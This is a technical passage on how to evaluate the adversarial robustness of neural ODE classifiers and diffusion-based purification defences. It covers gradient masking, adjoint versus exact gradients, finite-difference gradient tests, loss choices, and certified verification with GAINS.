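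Li and colleagues also tested DiffPure with 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps. With a deterministic denoising formula and the full gradient, its accuracy was always between 41.02% and 42.16%. The extra steps made the defence much harder to evaluate but added essentially no robustness.

Lee and Kim's own improved defence is harder to judge. It purifies each image eight times, with 470 denoising steps in total, so they did not compute its full gradient. They tried six surrogates, which gave accuracies from 55.82% to 62.73%, and reported the lowest. They were right to do so, but the spread of about seven points suggests that a better surrogate might reduce the accuracy further.

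### Design choices that looked good under a weak attack

A poor gradient can also reverse the ranking of two designs. GDMP, another purification defence, guides the denoising so that the cleaned image stays similar to the input. Lee and Kim tested it with two measures of similarity, mean squared error and a structural measure called SSIM:

| Guidance | BPDA attack | PGD with the surrogate gradient |
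|---|---|---|
| None | 75.23% | 38.44% |
| Mean squared error | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| SSIM | 74.02% | 6.88% |

Under BPDA, which replaces the purification with a simple approximation in the backward pass, guidance makes almost no difference. Under the surrogate attack, guidance is harmful, and the form with the highest clean accuracy is the worst. This makes sense because a cleaned image that stays close to the input also keeps more of the attacker's perturbation.

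Nie and colleagues had also reported that DiffPure makes adversarially trained classifiers more robust. Lee and Kim repeated the test with five denoising steps in both attack and defence, so that they could use the full gradient. Purification lowered the accuracy of one adversarially trained classifier from 69.03% to 58.24%, and to 52.97% at twice the noise level. For a TRADES classifier, it lowered accuracy from 55.32% to 54.02%, and to 51.52% at twice the noise level. Adding SODEF to a robust classifier likewise appeared to make it more robust under the adjoint attack, but made it less robust when the attack used backpropagation.

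### Where adjoint attacks succeeded

The adjoint method worked against some models in the SODEF experiments. The same attack code reduced the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 model with T = 1 to 0.10%. On CIFAR-100 with T = 10, it reduced an ordinary neural ODE classifier to 1.33% and TisODE, the regularised neural ODE of Yan and colleagues, to 4.06%. It failed only on SODEF, which scored 79.10%. A long integration time is therefore not enough to defeat the attack, and the difference must come from SODEF's training, which encourages contraction.

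The adjoint attack was also, for a time, the strongest one available against DiffPure. Kang, Song and Li compared it with earlier attacks, using the smaller classifier. The black-box attacks SPSA and Square Attack left 83.37% and 82.81% accuracy, a BPDA attack left 78.13%, and the adjoint attack left 70.64%, so Nie and colleagues had good reason to think their attack was strong.

An adjoint attack that reduces accuracy to 1% shows that the model is not robust. If accuracy stays at 60% or 80%, the model may be robust, or the adjoint gradient may have been too inaccurate for the attack to succeed.

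### What the papers disclose

Readers often cannot tell which gradient an attack used. Kang and colleagues name the solver for SODEF, a fifth-order Runge–Kutta method from torchdiffeq, but not the tolerance or the gradient method. Two years later, Lee and Kim reported in an appendix that the attack used the adjoint method. Huang and colleagues also leave out the gradient method. Lee and Kim name the gradient for every defence they test and give the step size of each surrogate for DiffPure, so others can interpret their results.

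Some papers report a transfer test instead of details about the gradient. The SODEF results show why this is a weak substitute. SODEF's accuracy was 57.76% under the direct attack and 60.9% on the transferred AutoAttack images. Because the direct attack looked stronger, comparing the two would not have revealed gradient masking. Better transferred examples then reduced accuracy to 52.2%, and a better gradient reduced it to 49.28%.

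*Robust Convolution Neural ODEs via Contractivity-promoting regularization* (2025) uses the same kind of comparison to support its claim that its method does not mask gradients. Its transferred examples were much weaker than its direct attack, by a wider margin than SODEF's. But they came from a separately trained model, whereas SODEF shares all its feature layers with the TRADES classifier. Examples usually transfer less well between models with different weights, so the wide margin may reflect a weak transfer attack. Attacking the regularised model again with backpropagation through the solver would test the claim directly and would probably take little compute on MNIST-sized inputs.

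## Running an attack and testing its gradient

An evaluator should first decide exactly what the deployed model is, then choose a gradient method, test the gradient, run the attack, confirm each adversarial example on the deployed model, and report the settings.

### Fixing the deployed model

The deployed model includes the solver, its step rule and tolerances, the numerical precision, the batch size, the size of the first trial step and the way the solve ends at time T, because all of these can change the output. It helps to put them all in one function that turns images into class scores, and to use that function for every number in the results.

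A neural ODE's solver can behave differently in training and at test time. *Efficient Certified Training and Robustness Verification of Neural ODEs* (Zeqiri, Müller and colleagues, 2023) describes a solver that computes its first step size from the current batch during training but uses a stored average at test time. An attack that left this model in training mode would use the wrong first step size and so attack a different function from the one used at test time.

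The evaluator also has to decide what the attacker controls. For defences that process a whole batch together, Croce and colleagues distinguish an attacker who can change one image from an attacker who can change all of them. The same distinction applies to a neural ODE that shares adaptive steps across the batch, even if its designers did not intend it as a batch defence.

### Choosing the gradient

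For an explicit solver, the default is to replay the accepted steps from stored states, as described in the section on limited memory. The program must record the steps again at every attack iteration because the perturbation changes them. Zeqiri and colleagues tested how easily a perturbation can do this, using an attack that tries to change only the solver's steps, not the label. On MNIST with ε = 0.1, the attack succeeded on 98.9% of images for a normally trained neural ODE and 99.3% for an adversarially trained one.

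If there isn't enough memory to compute the full gradient, Lee and Kim recommend using the exact gradient of a process with fewer steps instead of the adjoint method. Their advice is for diffusion models, but it also suits a neural ODE that behaves much like the deployed model when solved with fewer steps.

Attackers still use the adjoint method. The attack in *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) targets detectors that recognise AI-generated images by running a diffusion model's denoising steps in reverse. It treats this reverse process as a neural ODE and computes the gradient for PGD with the adjoint method to save memory. For images on which the attack fails, the attacker would need to test the gradient or repeat the attack with checkpointing.

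### A finite-difference test

The test compares the computed gradient with the change in loss that the model actually produces. Let F(x) be the attack's loss for image x, and let v be a direction, for example a random choice of +1 or −1 for every pixel. The central difference quotient is

$$D_v(h) = \frac{F(x + hv) - F(x - hv)}{2h}.$$

For small h, the finite-difference quotient of the loss along v should approximately equal the inner product of the gradient with v. Computing the quotient takes only two forward passes, so it doesn't depend on any backward code.

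In the −z² example with one Euler step, the deployed model maps z to z − z². With h = 0.01, the inputs 0.79 and 0.81 give outputs of 0.1659 and 0.1539, so the quotient is −0.012/0.02 = −0.6. This matches the solver's gradient and shows that the adjoint gradient of 0.68 is wrong. The evaluator must compute the quotient with the deployed solver, because an accurate ODE solution gives a quotient of 0.309 for the same two inputs. That value has the same sign as the adjoint gradient, so the evaluator would wrongly conclude that a sign-based attack could safely use the adjoint gradient.

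The choice of h is a compromise. If h is too large, the loss curves between the two points, and if it is too small, rounding errors swamp the difference. With a rounding error of η in each loss value, the error of the quotient is at most about

$$\frac{h^2}{6}\,|F'''| + \frac{\eta}{h}, \qquad \text{which is smallest at} \qquad h = \left(\frac{3\eta}{|F'''|}\right)^{1/3},$$

where F''' is the third derivative of the loss along v. Class scores around 10 have a rounding error of about 10⁻⁶ in single precision and 10⁻¹⁵ in double. If F''' is about 1, the best h is 0.014 in single precision, nearly half the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. In double precision it is 0.000014. The test should therefore run in double precision, even if the deployed model does not.

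For an adaptive solver, the procedure is:

1. Run the deployed model on an image and record the accepted steps.
2. Build a double-precision copy that takes exactly those steps, and check that its class scores match the deployed model's up to single-precision rounding.
3. Compute the gradient with the attack's own code, in the precision the attack uses.
4. Compute the quotient on the copy for several directions, with h running from 10⁻² down to 10⁻⁸ in factors of ten.
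5. Repeat the quotients with the solver free to choose its steps.

The fourth step tests the gradient code, and the fifth measures what a gradient with frozen steps leaves out. In the adaptive Heun example from the section on step sizes, an input of 0.07 gives a difference quotient of 0.44 with frozen steps and −0.12 with free steps. The replay code correctly computes the gradient with frozen steps, but that gradient has the wrong sign for very small changes to the input.

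Testing a range of h values is more informative than testing one:

| Behaviour of the quotient as h shrinks | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| It settles on the computed value | The gradient is correct along this direction |
| It settles on a different value | The code differentiates another function, or leaves out a term |
| It grows tenfold when h shrinks tenfold | The output jumps at this input, for example because the solver starts to reject a step |
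| It settles, then becomes erratic at very small h | Rounding error, so the settled value is the one to use |
| It keeps changing until rounding takes over | The loss is so rough that its gradient describes only minute changes |

The adaptive Heun model has a jump at an input of about 0.0526, where the solver first rejects its opening step. The finite-difference quotients there are about −8, −86 and −862 for h = 10⁻³, 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵. An evaluator who tried only one h might blame the gradient code for the mismatch between the quotient and the computed gradient.

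Networks with ReLU units have kinks, where the slope changes suddenly. If a kink lies between the two test points, the quotient averages the slopes on either side. A smaller h leaves fewer kinks between the points, which is another reason to use double precision.

### Measuring sign agreement

A difference quotient that matches the computed gradient along a few random directions is good evidence that the whole gradient is correct. If the match is poor, the natural measure of the harm to an ∞-norm PGD attack is the share of coordinates whose sign is correct, because the attack uses only the gradient's signs.

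If the exact gradient is available on a few images, the evaluator can compare all the signs. Otherwise, the evaluator can draw 200 pixels at random, compute a difference quotient for each, and count the matching signs, which takes 400 forward passes per image. If 180 of the 200 signs match, the estimated agreement is 90%, with a standard error of about two percentage points.

The plain share counts all pixels equally, but wrong signs do more harm on pixels with large gradients, as the section on integrating backwards explained. A weighted share W corrects for this by weighting each pixel by the size of its true gradient rᵢ. To first order, the gain from a PGD step is proportional to 2W − 1.

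The evaluator can also avoid computing the exact gradient by setting v to the signs of the computed gradient and taking the difference quotient of the loss along v. The result is (2W − 1) times the sum of the |rᵢ|, which is the rate at which the attack will raise the loss. If it is negative, the first PGD step moves in a direction that lowers the loss.

The evaluator should run these tests on perhaps twenty images, both at the start of the attack and after several iterations, and should include images that the attack failed to break. Clean images are often easy cases, and most of an attack's iterations are near the edge of the budget and near decision boundaries, where the solver may take different steps.

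### Losses for tiny gradients

Contraction makes the gradient small, but a small gradient alone does not weaken a sign-based attack. *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs* (2026) describes a way to measure how small the gradient should be. The largest finite-time Lyapunov exponent λ is the fastest average rate at which a small perturbation of the input grows between time 0 and T. The ODE can therefore multiply the gradient's length by at most e^(λT), so a tiny gradient is correct when λ is strongly negative. Because λ describes only infinitesimal perturbations, it doesn't show whether a larger one within the budget changes the label.

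Small gradients cause trouble in parts of the code that use a fixed threshold or constant. An adaptive adjoint solve has an absolute tolerance, and half precision rounds values below about 3 × 10⁻⁸ to zero. Attacks in the 2-norm often divide the gradient by its length plus a small constant, such as 10⁻¹², so a gradient of length 7 × 10⁻¹³ produces only about 40% of the intended step.

Cross-entropy makes the problem worse when the model is confident. Its derivative with respect to the correct class's score is p − 1, where p is the probability that the model assigns to that class. If the correct class leads every other by 18, single precision rounds p to exactly 1, and the derivative becomes zero. The attack's gradient then has no term for lowering the correct score and only very small terms for raising the others.

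The margin loss, which is the basis of the Carlini–Wagner attack, avoids this problem:

$$L_{\text{margin}} = \max_{k\neq y} g_k(x) - g_y(x).$$

The margin loss is the largest wrong-class logit minus the correct-class logit, so it is positive exactly when the model misclassifies the image. Its derivative is +1 with respect to the first logit and −1 with respect to the second, however confident the model is.

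AutoAttack's scale-free loss is the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores:

$$L_{\text{DLR}} = -\,\frac{g_y - \max_{k\neq y} g_k}{g_{(1)} - g_{(3)}}.$$

Scores of 40, 10 and 5, with the first class correct, give −30/35, or about −0.86. Multiplying all the scores by 100 gives the same value, so a defender cannot weaken the attack by inflating the scores.

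To keep cross-entropy, an evaluator can divide the scores by a constant before computing the loss, so that the top score typically leads the next by about 1. This doesn't change the predicted labels. The evaluator can also test the gradient by multiplying the loss by 1,024 and recomputing the gradient. With backpropagation through the solver, the signs should stay the same unless some values had rounded to zero. If many signs change in an adaptive adjoint gradient, its absolute tolerance was too loose for the original loss.

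Some dynamics contract so strongly that the final state carries almost no signal for the attack. Croce and colleagues met a comparable problem in a defence that cleans an image over several iterations. They averaged the gradients from the intermediate images instead of using only the final image's gradient, and ran APGD for 1,000 iterations. Accuracy fell from the published 51.02% to 3.7%. The equivalent for a neural ODE would be to apply the final layers to intermediate solver states, sum the losses, and check each resulting adversarial example on the full model.

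Replacing the ODE layer's backward pass with a simple approximation, as in BPDA, is a last resort. The designers of one purification defence reported 69.71% accuracy against an attack that approximated its backward pass with the identity function. The defence was differentiable, and when Croce and colleagues attacked it using its true gradient, accuracy fell to 33.7%.

### Restarts and iterations

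A single run with a single loss is rarely enough. Croce and colleagues attacked SODEF with cross-entropy, the Carlini–Wagner loss and a targeted DLR loss, which pushes the image towards one chosen wrong class at a time. These three losses are a good default. An image should count as broken if the attack succeeds with any loss or from any random starting point.

The evaluator should keep doubling the number of iterations until accuracy falls by no more than the sampling error, which is about 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 images at 50% accuracy. Convergence under one loss is weak evidence of robustness, as Huang and colleagues' 32-channel networks show. Going from 20 to 1,000 PGD steps cut SONet's accuracy from 53.67% to 19.62%, so the 20-step attack had not converged. SOBlock's accuracy fell only from 58.21% to 52.01%, which looks much closer to convergence, yet the Carlini–Wagner attack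 reduced it to 0%.

### Confirming the adversarial examples

The attack may use a double-precision copy of the model, frozen solver steps or a smoother solver, so its success count may not hold for the deployed model. The evaluator should save the perturbed images, check that they respect the budget and the pixel range, and run them through the deployed model. If that model receives 8-bit images, the saved images should first be rounded to multiples of 1/255.

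When an adaptive solver shares its steps across a batch, the prediction for one image depends on the others in the batch. Each adversarial example and each clean image should therefore go through the model twice, once alone and once in its batch. The main reported result should use the setting that matches the threat model.

### Signs of a failed attack

If a gradient-free attack breaks images that the gradient attack missed, then adversarial examples exist that the gradient attack failed to find. The comparison should be image by image, because the gradient attack can be stronger on average and still miss some. Both attacks should also use the same loss. Huang and colleagues used a margin loss for SPSA but cross-entropy for PGD, so SPSA's success does not show whether PGD missed images because of its gradient or its loss.

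Square Attack relies on class scores and can fail when a model is extremely confident, whereas RayS needs only the predicted label. Croce and colleagues used RayS on a defence that raises the classifier's confidence before classifying, and accuracy fell from a reported 79.2% to 66.6%. The undefended classifier also scored 66.6%, so the defence had not improved accuracy.

**Transferred examples beat direct ones.** This has the same meaning, and for a neural ODE the best source of transferred examples is usually a copy of the model with the same weights and a fixed-step solver. Direct examples beating transferred ones proves little, as the SODEF attacks showed. In *Robust Convolution Neural ODEs via Contractivity-promoting regularization*, the direct attack also beat the transferred one, but PGD was barely stronger than single-step FGSM (64.9% against 68.0% accuracy at a perturbation size of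 0.03). A nearly linear loss would produce that result, but so could an iterative attack with a poor gradient.

*Data-Driven Lipschitz Continuity* (2024) includes among its checks for gradient masking whether accuracy falls to zero as the budget grows. With pixels from 0 to 1 and ε = 1, the attacker can replace the image with any other, so a working attack must reduce accuracy to 0% on any model that predicts more than one class. If accuracy stays above 0%, the attack is broken at that budget and suspect at smaller ones. The step size has to grow with the budget, or the attack may not move far enough from the original image.

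When the adjoint solve is adaptive, an attack can be checked by tightening the backward tolerance while keeping the forward solver the same. If accuracy falls, numerical error was weakening the attack. A stable result does not prove that the gradient is right, because the mismatch with a coarse deployed solver remains. Changing the forward tolerance is a different experiment, since it changes the model.

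### Bounds from verification

Every attack gives an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. Verification gives a lower bound, called certified accuracy, which is the share of images for which a program proves that no allowed perturbation changes the label.

A simple verifier replaces each number in the network with an interval. For the one-step model z − z² and inputs between 0.7 and 0.9, z² lies between 0.49 and 0.81, so interval arithmetic puts the output between −0.11 and 0.41. The true range is 0.09 to 0.21. If a positive output means the correct class, the model is robust here, but interval arithmetic cannot prove it because its range includes negative values. Straight-line bounds on z² give a range of 0.09 to 0.22, which is enough for a proof, because they account for both terms depending on the same z.

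Adaptive solvers are hard to verify because a range of inputs leads to a continuous range of step sizes. The GAINS framework of Zeqiri and colleagues uses a solver that can only double, keep or halve its step size. When the bounds on the error estimate allow more than one choice, GAINS follows each one. It merges branches that reach the same time with the same step size, so the number of solver steps to analyse grows roughly with the square of the integration time instead of exponentially.

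They compared certified accuracy with accuracy under a 200-step PGD attack on the first 1,000 MNIST test images:

| Training | Clean | ε = 0.10, attack / certified | ε = 0.20, attack / certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8% | 23.2% / 0% | 0.3% / 0% |
| Adversarial | 99.2% | 95.4% / 0% | 59.4% / 0% |
| GAINS, trained at 0.11 | 95.5% | 91.5% / 89.0% | 21.4% / 0.2% |
| GAINS, trained at 0.22 | 91.8% | 88.5% / 86.8% | 84.5% / 79.7% |

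For the last model at ε = 0.20, the true robust accuracy lies within a five-point range, and no better gradient could push it below 79.7%. The model's accuracy under attack hardly falls as the budget doubles, which might have looked like gradient masking without the certificates. For the adversarially trained model, the true robust accuracy could be anywhere between 0% and 59.4%, since a certified accuracy of zero means only that the method found no proof of robustness.

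The certificates apply to the restricted solver, not to ordinary DOPRI5. Switching seems to have little effect on accuracy, since Zeqiri and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between models with the two solvers. A model with fixed steps needs no special solver, because it unrolls into an ordinary network that existing verifiers can handle.

Scale is the main limitation. The MNIST models have about 46,000 parameters, and on CIFAR-10 Zeqiri and colleagues report results only for ε = 0.001, which is about a quarter of one grey level and 31 times smaller than the usual budget. At that budget, 57.1% of images were certifiably robust and 57.6% survived the attack.

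Exact verification also faces a theoretical barrier. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that, for a class of discretized neural ODEs with only five dimensions, deciding whether a trajectory reaches a given region is NP-complete when the number of steps is written in unary, and undecidable when the number of steps is unlimited. These are worst-case results, so a given trained model may be much easier to verify. GAINS avoids the barrier because it is incomplete, meaning it sometimes fails to find a proof. Another approach relies on convexity, but according to *Learning Aligned Stability in Neural ODEs Reconciling Accuracy with Robustness* (2025), extending it from two classes to many is still an open problem.

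### What a report should state

- The solver, step rule, tolerances, first step size, precision and test batch size of the deployed model.
- The threat model, including the norm, the budget and whether the attacker controls one image or the whole batch.
- The gradient method, with the backward solver and tolerances for an adjoint, or whether the step sizes were frozen for backpropagation.
- The result of the finite-difference test, with the range of h and the share of matching signs.
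- The losses, step sizes, iterations, restarts and random draws, and the accuracy after doubling the iterations.
- The number of test images, and the accuracy under each attack separately as well as under all of them combined.
- The results of a gradient-free attack, a transfer attack and an attack with a very large budget.
- Whether the final count comes from the deployed model, and whether it classified the images alone or in batches.
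- Certified accuracy, if available, and the solver to which it applies.
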